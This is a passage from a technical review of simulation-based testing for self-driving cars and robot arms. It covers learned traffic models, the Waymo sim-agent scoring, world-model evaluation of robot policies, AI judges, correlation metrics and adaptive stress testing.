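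$$\max_\theta \sum_t\sum_i \log q_\theta\left(m_t^i\mid \text{map, recent motion}\right)$$

where $m_t^i$ is the movement that road user $i$ made at step $t$. Its developers also shift some of the training positions slightly off the recorded path, so that the model gets some practice at continuing from its own small errors.

Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART to simulate traffic in nuPlan and always picked the most probable movement, which makes a test repeatable. But if 95% of drivers give way in some situation, every simulated driver will give way, and the test will leave out the 5% who don't, even though they are the most likely to cause a crash.

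To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to recorded paths and teach a network to predict the noise. To simulate traffic, they start from random paths and have the network remove the noise step by step, guided by the map and by what has happened so far. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives each position of each road user its own noise level. The simulator can therefore insert the ego's latest true position as a noise-free value, and the predicted paths of the others adapt to it. To save computing time, it generates paths only for the road users that interact most with the ego, and the rest repeat their recorded paths.

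Both methods can produce swerves, hesitation and lane changes that IDM cannot. But both learn from logs, so they inherit the counterfactual problem.

### How Waymo scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the best-known test of simulated road users. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded motion, then simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. Each recording contains only one real future, so the challenge measures how probable that future is under the 32 simulated ones.

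For each road user, the 2023 version compares nine measures. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their turning equivalents), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two describe position on the road (distance to its edge and whether the road user leaves it). For each measure, the scoring program builds a histogram of the simulated values. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the logged speed, that speed gets a likelihood of 0.25. The program then averages the likelihoods $p_t$ over time on a logarithmic scale:

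$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

The final score is a weighted average of these values, in which collisions and leaving the road count double. The method gives higher scores to models whose simulated futures vary. One of Waymo's own models scored 0.421 when its 32 futures differed and 0.338 when they were identical.

In Waymo's 2023 challenge, simulated road users that kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. Montali and colleagues set a practical ceiling of 0.722 by scoring a copy of the recorded future. The copy scores below 1 because the histograms used for scoring pool different moments of a run. Copying the recording is log replay, in which road users react to nothing. Entrants cannot submit it because Waymo keeps the recorded futures secret, but a model can approach the ceiling without learning to react.

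The scoring has changed since, so results from different years are not comparable. The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The 2025 version added red-light violations to the scoring, and SMART-R1, a later model related to SMART, has scored 0.7855 on it. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but its leaderboard remains open.

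Entrants must also simulate the ego. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page requires the ego's model and the model for everyone else to choose each move independently of one another, given what has already happened, so that the traffic could in principle work with a new version of the ego's software. But the same entrant supplies both models and normally trains them on the same logs. In the merge, the simulated driver behind eases off because the ego usually goes in front in such situations, and the simulated ego then does so. The driver never faces an ego that does something else, so the score cannot show whether the driver would react. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that testing entries against an ego the entrants do not control would be valuable.

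### When the ego departs from the log

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, June 2026) runs that kind of test. It has 2,636 nuPlan scenes, each with one second of history and eight seconds of simulation. The ego vehicle follows a path that differs from the log and that the traffic model neither sets nor receives in advance.

To create these paths, Zhang, Peng and colleagues selected scenes with other vehicles close by and ran a planner 16 times in each, with added randomness and without giving it the route. A program removed paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, exceeded the limits of vehicle motion or had no effect on others. People then checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene. The ego mainly changes its speed in 937 scenes, its position across the road in 900, and its direction in 799. When the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion, at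 least one collides with the ego in 83% of the scenes.

The researchers trained six traffic models on the same nuPlan data and ran each in two ways, first moving everyone including the ego vehicle, then everyone except the ego. The collision count is the average number of vehicles per scene that collided with the ego and were at fault. A vehicle is not at fault if it was stationary or the ego hit it from behind.

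| Traffic model | Average distance from log (m) | Collisions, model moves the ego | Collisions, ego departs from log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.9829 |
| CTG (diffusion) | 1.94 | 0.2527 | 0.6195 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 1.16 | 0.0819 | 0.2276 |
| MTR (path prediction) | 2.55 | 0.0781 | 0.1457 |
| SMART (next movement) | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.1419 |
| CATK (SMART with further training) | 0.80 | 0.0095 | 0.1426 |
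| TrajTok (next movement) | 0.83 | 0.0099 | 0.1407 |

All six models react to some extent, since they collide much less than replayed traffic does. But SMART's collision count rises about elevenfold, from 0.0125 to 0.1419, when it no longer controls the ego vehicle. When SMART controls everyone, the ego vehicle does what SMART predicts.

The increase has two causes that the experiment does not separate. SMART no longer controls the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle behaves in ways chosen to create conflict, whereas under SMART's control it mostly drives as the human did. Having a separate model drive the ego vehicle normally in the same scenes would show how much of the increase comes from each cause.

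Better realism did not reliably bring better reactions. CATK improves on SMART in every realism measure, but its collision figure with the independent ego is 0.0007 higher, or about two collisions across the whole benchmark. That difference is too small for this test to separate the two models' reactions. MTR stays further from the log than CTG and has less realistic motion, yet it has less than a quarter as many collisions. Across all six models, a closer fit to the log is loosely associated with fewer collisions (a rank correlation of 0.6, calculated from the table), but there is no visible link among the best three.

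In one published example, the ego vehicle merges from a ramp earlier than it did in the recording, so the car behind has to give way. When CTG controls the car behind, that car stays close to its recorded motion and hits the ego vehicle. With CATK, it slows down too little to avoid a collision. With TrajTok, it brakes in time.

The best rate for recalculating everyone's motion differs between the two kinds of test. With an independent ego, most models react better when they recalculate more than once a second, because they take its latest movements into account sooner. In Waymo's challenge, earlier studies found that recalculating less often gives more realistic results, because there is no independent ego to react to and each recalculation adds a little error. A developer who tunes a traffic model for the leaderboard may therefore make it slower to react.

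A low collision count does not mean that simulated cars react realistically. A car that brakes whenever the ego comes near would do very well on this benchmark, although real drivers would often hold their course. SMART's vehicles may also have avoided some collisions by moving implausibly, since they accelerated or braked harder than 6 m/s² in 9.7% of time steps, compared with 0.16% in the log. The ego also follows a path fixed in advance, so it drives on when a simulated car fails to give way, whereas a real ego vehicle might have braked.

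### One planner, different traffic

nuPlan-R runs the same planners with IDM cars and with diffusion-based cars. The table gives their scores from 0 to 100 on a set of difficult scenes.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with learned corrections) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM as planner (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
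| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| The human's recorded path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two planners that perform best when the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other cars fall behind both learned planners when a diffusion model controls them. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from IDM's simple behaviour. This is plausible, because PDM-Closed generates its own plans with IDM, so in IDM traffic the other cars follow a rule it already uses.

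The opposite bias is also possible. Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF learned to imitate the nuPlan logs, and the diffusion cars learned from the same kind of data. A learned planner may do better among them just because the traffic resembles its training data. *CaRL* (2025) similarly reports that planners trained by imitation do fairly well among replayed cars but have difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. The higher score for the human's path is reassuring, since people near a human driver should behave roughly as they did in the log, but replayed traffic would pass that check too.

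Some of the change may come from the scoring. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that certain nuPlan rules indirectly reward staying close to the human's path. These rules penalise even safe alternatives, and the penalty grows as reactive traffic makes the human's path harder to follow.

When Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM with SMART for 14 planners, nearly all overall scores fell, although many planners improved in lane changes and turns, where IDM vehicles had interacted poorly with them. In nuPlan-R, by contrast, four of the five purely learned planners scored higher than they had with IDM. The two studies used partly different scenes, but both traffic models learned from nuPlan, and both teams present theirs as more realistic than IDM. A planner's change in score therefore depends on which learned model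 replaces IDM, and neither study includes real drives that could show which model is more realistic.

### Reactions that nobody recorded

More logs of ordinary driving would reveal little about how people react to odd driving, because the car that recorded them rarely does anything odd. A new driving policy might halt halfway through a merge, or creep forward and then give way. Few recorded drivers have faced that, so a traffic model has to extrapolate from how they respond to normal driving. Smoothing can also make hard braking look gentler in the recordings than it was, and people may change their habits once robotaxis become common.

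Simulated agents that are too accommodating hide a policy's failures, while careless ones cause crashes that would not happen on real roads. Either error can reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose a bold policy crashes whenever the driver behind does not slow down, which happens in 1 real merge in 500, and a cautious policy crashes in 1 merge in 1,000 because it sometimes stops at the end of the ramp. The cautious policy is twice as safe. If simulated drivers fail to slow down in only 1 merge in 5,000, the bold policy appears five times as safe as the cautious one. If they fail to slow down in 1 merge in 50, it appears twenty times as dangerous. The developer would wrongly release the bold policy in the first case and reject it in the second, even though it could be fixed.

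The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of realistic simulation. It treats realistic behaviour and robustness to situations outside the recorded data as separate goals, which may need different models and tests.

Until someone measures the true rate of refusal, a developer can at least run the merge with several assumed rates and check whether the verdict changes. This requires simulated drivers whose behaviour an engineer can adjust. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes such a model. It scored 0.7145 on Waymo's 2025 measure, lower than the best imitation models, but most of those offer no such control, so the lower score may well be acceptable for this purpose.

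### A pedestrian at the kerb

AETHER's pedestrian model shows how little data there can be on the reaction that matters most. Near the kerb, a simulated pedestrian steps into the road within the next $\Delta t$ seconds with probability $1-e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$. The rate $\lambda$ depends on the situation:

$$\log\lambda=-2.089+0.197g+2.0y+0.093t_w+0.621c-4.474d+2.024v$$

Here $g$ is the time in seconds until the nearest approaching car arrives, $y$ is 1 if that car is giving way and 0 otherwise, $t_w$ is how long the pedestrian has waited, $c$ is 1 at a marked crossing, $d$ is the distance to the kerb in metres, and $v$ is walking speed. If no car is approaching, a constant of 0.889 replaces the term for $g$. The pedestrian reacts to where cars were 0.6 seconds earlier and, once in the road, can hurry, stop or turn back.

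If a pedestrian has stood at the kerb for five seconds, away from a marked crossing, and a car is four seconds away, the rate of stepping out is 0.43 per second, which gives a 35% chance within the next second. The chance rises to 96% if the car is giving way.

Li and colleagues fitted most of the coefficients to 7,147 moments from nuScenes, including 1,138 in which a pedestrian entered the road. But a car was giving way in only about 86 (1.2%) of the 7,147 moments, so they set the coefficient for giving way to 2.0 themselves. In their tests, pedestrians stepped out earlier in 92% of the cases where the ego gave way. This confirms that the program works as designed, but it is weak evidence of how real people respond to a driverless car that slows down for them.

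The model also assumes that nobody steps out when a car is less than two seconds away, unless the car is giving way. The data contain 92 such moments, and nobody stepped out in any of them. By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate could still be about 3% per moment, and perhaps higher because moments from the same pedestrian are not independent. People rarely step out at the last second, but a safety test should include those who do. To cover them, Li and colleagues ran separate tests in which they timed the pedestrian to enter the lane when the ego was between half a second and six seconds away.

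The model was fitted only to people who eventually crossed, which probably makes the simulated pedestrians too willing to cross. Too few decisions by cyclists and other riders were recorded to fit their coefficients, so all of those are assumptions. The older alternatives are worse in other ways. A scripted pedestrian that starts walking when the ego vehicle is within a set time of reaching it will also start when that vehicle is on a parallel road. Pedestrians governed by "social forces", which push them away from obstacles as if they were particles, collided with the ego vehicle in 23% of test cases, compared with less than 1% for AETHER's pedestrians. None of these pedestrian models was used in the 656-pair traffic comparison, which replayed the motion of recorded pedestrians.

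### Practising against copies

Self-play can expose simulated drivers to unusual situations without any recordings of them. Copies of one policy control every road user and learn by trial and error. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave each copy a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Over 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, the copies encountered many situations that no log contains.

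The drawback is that copies can settle on habits that suit only each other. Nothing in that reward stops a driver from reversing to its destination or using the wrong side of the road if the others adapt. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore trained a small model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{human}}\,\Vert\,\pi\right)\right]$$

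The second term grows when the policy $\pi$ gives a low probability to actions that have a high probability under the imitation model $\pi_{\text{human}}$. Training averages this term over the situations the policy itself gets into, including those after a mistake, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

The resulting policy caused a collision in 0.7% of cases when driving among replayed human traffic, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data and 1.6% for a version of SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset. Half an hour of human driving data was enough to remove most of the incompatible habits that this test can detect.

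But the human drivers in that test were recordings, so it shows how well the policy avoids people who do not react to it. It does not show whether the policy reacts as a person would when the vehicle being tested drives strangely. In situations missing from the logs, the imitation model is also extrapolating, and the policy's behaviour comes largely from the penalty for collisions. Self-play may therefore produce drivers that avoid crashes better than real people do, which is good in a car but makes simulated traffic too forgiving of the tested vehicle's mistakes.

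A developer may also fill a simulated street with copies of the policy under test, and policies tend to do well among their own copies. The policy trained with 30 minutes of human data had a collision rate of 0.2% among its copies and 2.0% among replayed humans, although about two thirds of the collisions with replayed humans were not its fault. Copies share the same habits, so two of them may pass each other smoothly in a narrow street where a human would have expected the opposite move. They also share the same weaknesses, so if the policy always waits for the other car to go first, two copies can block a junction indefinitely, and if it brakes late for a queue, every copy in the line brakes late.

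Testers need to include scenes in which cars running the same driving system meet, because cars from a large fleet meet on real streets. The share of these cars in traffic is part of the exposure distribution, and it rises with every car the developer adds to a city.

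## Testing robots that handle objects and work near people

A robot arm has to touch things to succeed, while a simulated car that touches something has usually failed. The result of that contact depends on friction, on how a fingertip or a sponge deforms, and on exactly where two surfaces meet. People also interact with such a robot in more ways than they do with a car on the road. They may take an object out of its gripper, lean on its arm or stand where it needs to go.

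### One step of simulated contact

A physics simulator such as MuJoCo, which is widely used in robotics, advances the scene in short steps, often of 2 milliseconds. Suppose a gripper holds a 0.4-kilogram mug between two fingers that each press with a force of 5 newtons. In every step, the simulator does the following:

1. It compares the shapes of the fingers and the mug and lists the points where they touch or overlap.
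2. It calculates how everything would move without contact forces. Gravity alone would give the mug a downward speed of about 2 centimetres per second by the end of the step.
3. It searches for contact forces that keep the surfaces from passing through each other and, if possible, from sliding. The friction force $f_t$ at each contact cannot exceed the pressing force $f_n$ times the friction coefficient $\mu$:

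$$|f_t|\le\mu f_n$$

4. It applies these forces, updates all speeds and positions, and starts again.

The mug weighs 3.92 newtons, and the two fingers together can supply up to $10\mu$ newtons of friction, so the grip holds if $\mu$ is at least 0.392. With a simulated coefficient of 0.42, the limit is 4.2 newtons and the mug stays in place. If the real coefficient is 0.37, the fingers can supply only 3.7 newtons. The mug's downward speed then increases by about 1 millimetre per second with each step, and it slides 4 centimetres in less than 0.4 seconds, far enough to slip out of most fingertips. An error of 0.05 in the coefficient therefore makes the grasp succeed in simulation when the real robot would drop the mug. If a driving simulator overestimated tyre grip by the same proportion, braking distances would come out about 12% too short, which would change the result only in close calls.

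A simulator can mislead even if its average friction coefficient is correct. If glaze, dust and damp make the coefficient vary around 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the robot will drop about 18% of mugs, but a simulator that always uses 0.42 will show no drops. Developers therefore often vary friction, mass and lighting at random between runs, a technique called domain randomisation. The simulated drop rate then depends on how much variation they choose. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives a drop rate of 0.3%, and 0.06 gives 32%.

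Simulators also simplify contact to save computing time. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, which can let a firmly held object creep through the fingers. Many simulators represent the contact patch of a rubber fingertip as a few points, which resist twisting differently from a real patch. Towels and ropes are even harder to simulate because they have no fixed shape and can touch themselves in many places. An engineer has to measure or guess the stiffness and friction of each material.

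### Testing a policy inside generated video

A video world model does not need these measurements because it learns what tends to happen next from recordings. As in driving, the policy acts on images the model generates.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight publicly released policies this way in *RoboWorld*. They trained a world model on DROID, a large public set of robot-arm recordings, and compared its results with RoboArena, a leaderboard of trials on real robots with the same equipment. Each generated run starts from the first camera images of a real RoboArena trial and lasts 30 seconds. All 4,186 runs took about 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, without anyone having to reset a table between runs.

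The generated scenes are usually stable until the gripper touches an object, which may then break apart, change shape or disappear. The model is therefore least reliable during contact, which usually determines whether the task succeeds.

Errors also build up because most world models learn to continue real video, but during a test they have to continue their own. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows an existing model, Ctrl-World, turning a bowl into a shapeless blob within seconds. To reduce these errors, the researchers trained the model further on its own output. The model generates up to nine short clips in a row, then 16 alternative continuations, and training favours the continuations closest to the real recording. In 11-second runs, the improved model stayed closer to the recording than Ctrl-World did in about 98% of comparisons. But this training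 needs a recording of what followed the same actions, so it cannot directly correct predictions for actions that nobody recorded.

A world model can also show the robot making a different movement from the one the policy commanded, in which case the test scores the wrong movement. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, compared ways of giving a video model the robot's intended actions, and scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. The model scored 0.158 without any action input. Feeding the actions in through the network's attention layers raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing the intended movement as an extra image layer raised it to 0.353.

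Wu and colleagues point out that video data often doesn't show actions and physical states, some of which affect whether a robot's grasp holds. A mug with a friction coefficient of 0.42 looks much like one with 0.37, so a model given only images can at best learn how often mugs with that appearance slip.

### Who decides whether the robot succeeded

A physics simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can check whether a mug ended up on the shelf. A generated video has no such record, so a person or another AI model has to watch it to check the result.

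RoboWorld's judge is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. It receives one frame per second and gives a score from 0 to 5, where 5 means the robot completed the task. If the world model breaks down, the policy gets partial credit for its progress, with 1 point if the breakdown happens as the arm approaches the object, 3 at first contact and 4 after that. These scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The correlation was 0.901 with a plain success rate, partly because that measure counts it as the policy's failure when the world model makes an object vanish.

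On roughly 100 runs that people also scored, GPT-4o's average score was about one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. The scoring procedure also inflates scores, because GPT-4o scores the two halves of a run separately and only the better score counts. A robot that places a cup correctly and later knocks it over still gets 5.

Ma and colleagues tested AI judges on a larger scale. They took 324,000 short generated segments from more than 100 teams' entries to a public challenge and chained them into roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full runs of 20 to 30 segments each. People scored each run from 0 to 3, mainly by whether it ended the same way as the real trial. An AI judge trained on such scores gave exactly the same score as people on 88% of more than 5,000 videos. But when an AI model rated only how physically plausible the contact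 looked, its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with the human scores across the entries. AI judges seem to be much better at recognising a finished task than impossible physics.

Ordinary measures of video quality can also mislead. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, because a world model that ignores the robot's actions and repeats a still image has a perfectly steady background. Ma and colleagues report that their own world model, GigaWorld-1, scored 14.9% higher than a general-purpose video model on an average of six video measures. This doesn't mean that its predicted success rates are 14.9% more accurate.

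Results depend on the definition of success, too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, note that policies often score above 95% at grasping an object. When their simulated test also required the robot to grasp a specified part of the object, the best policy scored 80%. Five policies all scored between 0% and 3% at another task, putting a peg in a hole. One grasped the peg in 47% of trials and lined it up in 19%, while another grasped it in 39% and never lined it up. Pass-or-fail scoring would rate these two policies as equally bad, although their developers need to fix different problems.

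Xu and colleagues conclude that conventional scores overstate fine manipulation skill by up to 70%. That figure reflects both stricter scoring and changed conditions. For example, severe lighting changes cut a score from 80% to 15%.

### What a correlation can hide

Most studies of simulated robot tests report a Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ has a real success rate $x_i$ and a simulated one $y_i$, it is

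$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. It equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, wherever that line is and however steep. Take three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| B | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
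| C | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The deviations from the average are −20, 0 and 20 for the real rates and −15, 0 and 15 for the simulated ones, so $r=600/\sqrt{800\times450}=1$. The simulator ranks the policies correctly but overstates each success rate by at least 30 points. A developer can use the ranking to choose which policy to improve, but a warehouse that requires 85% success and relies on the simulated rates would accept policy C, which fails four times in ten on the real robot.

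The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of success rates, so it ignores the size of the gaps between policies. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER, proposed a measure that takes those gaps into account. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) finds, for each policy $i$, the worst mistake the simulator makes in comparing it with any other policy $j$, and averages these over all $N$ policies:

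$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|x_i-x_j|\;\mathbf 1\big[(y_i<y_j)\ne(x_i<x_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If the simulator swapped the scores of B and C, each would have a violation of 0.20 and A would have none, giving an MMRV of 0.133. If B's real rate were 58% instead of 40%, the same swap would give an MMRV of only 0.013, since choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal policies does little harm. In the table above, MMRV is 0, the best possible value, so it does not reveal the overstatement either.

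A correlation also depends on which policies are tested. Almost any simulator can distinguish a well-trained policy from a barely trained one, so including both raises $r$. The same simulator may still be unable to distinguish between two strong candidates for release.

### How closely the models match real robots

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller world model that runs on one consumer graphics card. It learned each task from about 600 recorded episodes, which one person can collect in about six hours. They tested four types of policy, both during and at the end of training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements of objects in the model and in reality. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated,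 but policies tended to score slightly higher in the model on every task except block pushing. The arrangements came from the range the model had trained on, so the comparison provides little evidence about unusual ones. Including half-trained policies probably also strengthened the correlation.

Bardhan and colleagues compared three policies on three tasks, with 5 real and 11 generated runs of each policy on each task. They scored partial progress, such as reaching the banana, grasping it and lifting it. Scores in their world model had a correlation of 0.822 with real scores and an MMRV of 0.006, compared with 0.796 and 0.053 for Ctrl-World. With so few policies and tasks, the two correlations are indistinguishable. One failed real run can also move a score by up to 20 points, which could easily change a ranking and therefore the MMRV. The tasks were easier in both world models than in reality.

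In *BWM* (2026), the world model's results have a correlation of 0.978 with success rates in another simulator, RoboTwin, rather than on real robots. The comparison covers five policies, all versions of one model trained on between 10% and 100% of the same data. A world model could rank these policies well just by detecting the improvement from more training data.

*BWM* also includes a hardware test, with a single policy that attempted six tasks 25 times each.

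| Test environment | Fold towel | Open drawer | Stack cups | Push ball | Push block | Wipe board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 64% | 56% | 52% | 32% | 64% | 36% | 51% |
| Ctrl-World | 76% | 80% | 56% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 79% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 100% | 92% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| WorldGym | 72% | 76% | 24% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| BWM, trained on successes only | 100% | 80% | 64% | 96% | 100% | 84% | 87% |
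| BWM, trained on failures too | 88% | 80% | 44% | 36% | 80% | 24% | 59% |

The three rival models and the success-only version of BWM overstate the average by 27 to 42 points. Ctrl-World did slightly better than BWM in the comparison with RoboTwin (0.986), but its correlation across these six real tasks was only 0.19. The first figure compares policies and the second compares tasks, but a good score against a simulator did not guarantee accurate results on hardware.

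Adding failed attempts to BWM's training data lowered its average from 87% to 59%, close to the real average of 51%. A model trained without recordings of failures, which operators often delete, tends to show the ball rolling into the box even after a bad push.

Success rates in the improved BWM still differ from the real robot's by an average of 14.7 percentage points per task. Much of that could be chance, since two sets of 25 trials with the same true success rate would differ by about 11 points on average. The correlation of 0.908 across the six tasks has a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.99. It shows only that the model can predict which tasks are hard for this one policy, not that it can rank different policies on real robots.

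Ma and colleagues also found that rival world models often predicted more successes than the real robot achieved, in tests on four tasks that included putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes. GigaWorld-1's predictions were closer to the real rates, but they say that world models' tendency to underestimate failures during contact remains a problem.

RoboWorld has the best evidence for ranking policies, because it compares its scores for eight policies with real trials. The correlation was 0.989, with a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 0.998. Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and no robot was tested in the places shown in the edited images. The result shows that a new background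 hardly changed the ranking inside the model, which would also happen if the model failed to simulate whatever makes a mine tunnel difficult.

World models are therefore already useful for choosing which policies to test on a real robot. A developer still needs some real trials to support a claim about a success rate, as in Badithela and colleagues' SureSim method.

### When a person reaches for the object

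A test that includes a person has to reproduce both the physics of their body and their behaviour. When a robot hands someone a mug, for example, it has to judge when the person has a firm hold. If it lets go 0.2 seconds too early, the mug falls about 20 centimetres before the person's fingers close. A simulation in which the hand always closes on time would never reveal this fault.

Engineers can estimate the force of an accidental bump by treating the body as a spring. If all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, the peak force is

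$$F=v\sqrt{mk}$$

where $v$ is the speed of contact, $m$ the effective mass of robot and body part together, and $k$ the stiffness of the body part. At 1 metre per second, with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the force is about 210 newtons. Doubling the stiffness raises it to 300. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, uses this kind of model and limits the force on each part of the body. Engineers can check the result by having the robot strike a force sensor, so nobody has to get hurt. A sensor can't show how often a hand will be in the way, and for that a test needs people or a model of them.

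Crowd simulators for mobile robots commonly use optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a rule under which two walkers each make half the correction needed to avoid a collision. If a robot and a person approach head-on in a corridor and need 60 centimetres between their centres to pass, each moves 30 centimetres aside. A robot that has learned to rely on people moving aside will hit someone who is looking at a phone and keeps walking straight. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) also tested a robot that the simulated pedestrians could not see. This prevents the robot from relying on them to make way but, like log replay in driving, it can make a sensible robot look unsafe.

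People in real crowds make room for a robot. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) ran a robot through a university cafeteria 488 times. A planner that did not model people's cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. A crowd simulator therefore needs to make simulated people cooperate about as often as real people do.

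*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) tests household robots by putting a simulated robot and a humanoid avatar in the same virtual home. In one task, the robot has to find the person and follow them at a safe distance. In another, the two tidy up together. A program usually controls the avatar, but a real person can take over with a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset. The researchers had 30 participants do this and found that the automated tests gave an indication of how robot policies would rank with real partners.

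That is encouraging but weak evidence. The study with human participants compared only two robot policies, and two rankings of two policies agree half the time by chance. The robot and the home were simulated, so nobody could bump into the robot or feel uneasy as it came close. The simulator also attached objects to the gripper once the gripper was near enough, so they could not slip.

A later benchmark on the same platform, *PARTNR* (2024), shows why tests still need real partners. When real people worked in the virtual home with a robot controlled by a language model, the pair needed about 1.1 times as many steps as a person working alone. Measuring only whether the pair finished the task would not have shown that the robot slowed its partner down.

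The evidence these studies provide for simulated people is much weaker than the evidence now available for simulated object handling. RoboWorld compared eight policies with trials on physical robots, and even the small study by Bardhan and colleagues included 45 real runs. The comparison in *Habitat 3.0* had no physical robot. A stronger test would run several policies with simulated people and then run the same policies on a real robot among real participants, counting interruptions, near-contacts and failed handovers in both. Safety rules would exclude the most dangerous situations from the real trials, so the simulated people would remain unchecked in the situations where their behaviour matters most.

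## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they happen

A simulator can run encounters that would be too dangerous to stage with real people, but if its traffic is realistic, those encounters are as rare as in real traffic. If 2 encounters in 10 million end in a crash, a developer has to simulate five million on average to see one. Developers therefore steer simulations towards dangerous situations, for two purposes that need different methods. They can use any believable example of a failure to repair a policy, but to decide whether to release it, they need its failure rate, which also depends on how often the dangerous situations occur. The number of crashes a search finds doesn't give that rate, because 500 crashes may all be versions of something that happens once a century.

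### Finding the likeliest failure

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program called the solver controls everything in the simulation except the policy under test. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where the failure was a near mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In the merge, it would work like this:

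1. The solver chooses the next disturbance, such as how hard the driver behind accelerates.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the policy act and moves the scene forward.
3. The simulator reports how probable that disturbance was under its traffic model, and whether the cars have collided.
4. The solver uses these reports to choose better disturbances in the next run.

The goal, as *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines it, is the most probable run that ends in failure:

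$$\max_{b_0,\dots,b_t} P(s_0,b_0,\dots,s_t,b_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_t\in E$$

where $b_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the scene and $E$ the set of failures. Most early runs end harmlessly, so the reward includes a penalty for runs without a failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional extra term that distinguishes between harmless runs, for example by how close the cars came.

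Suppose the merge fails if the driver behind gains 2 m/s within two seconds. The traffic model draws that driver's acceleration every half second from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The driver can gain the speed by accelerating at 4 m/s² for half a second or at 1 m/s² for the full two seconds. The probability density of a sequence of accelerations $b_t$ is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\sum b_t^2)$, which gives $e^{-8}$ for the short burst and $e^{-2}$ for the steady acceleration. The steady acceleration is about 400 times as likely, so the solver returns it, and the engineer learns that quite ordinary driving can cause the crash.

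The ranking depends on the traffic model, and real drivers do not pick a new acceleration every half second. The failure rate also depends on the combined probability of all failures, not just the most likely one. If the most likely path to a crash has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other paths are each half as likely, the policy crashes about once in 2,000 runs.

Lee also describes a version that looks for runs in which one system fails and another does not. A developer could use it to find situations that a new release handles worse than the old one.

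### Turning one road user against the ego

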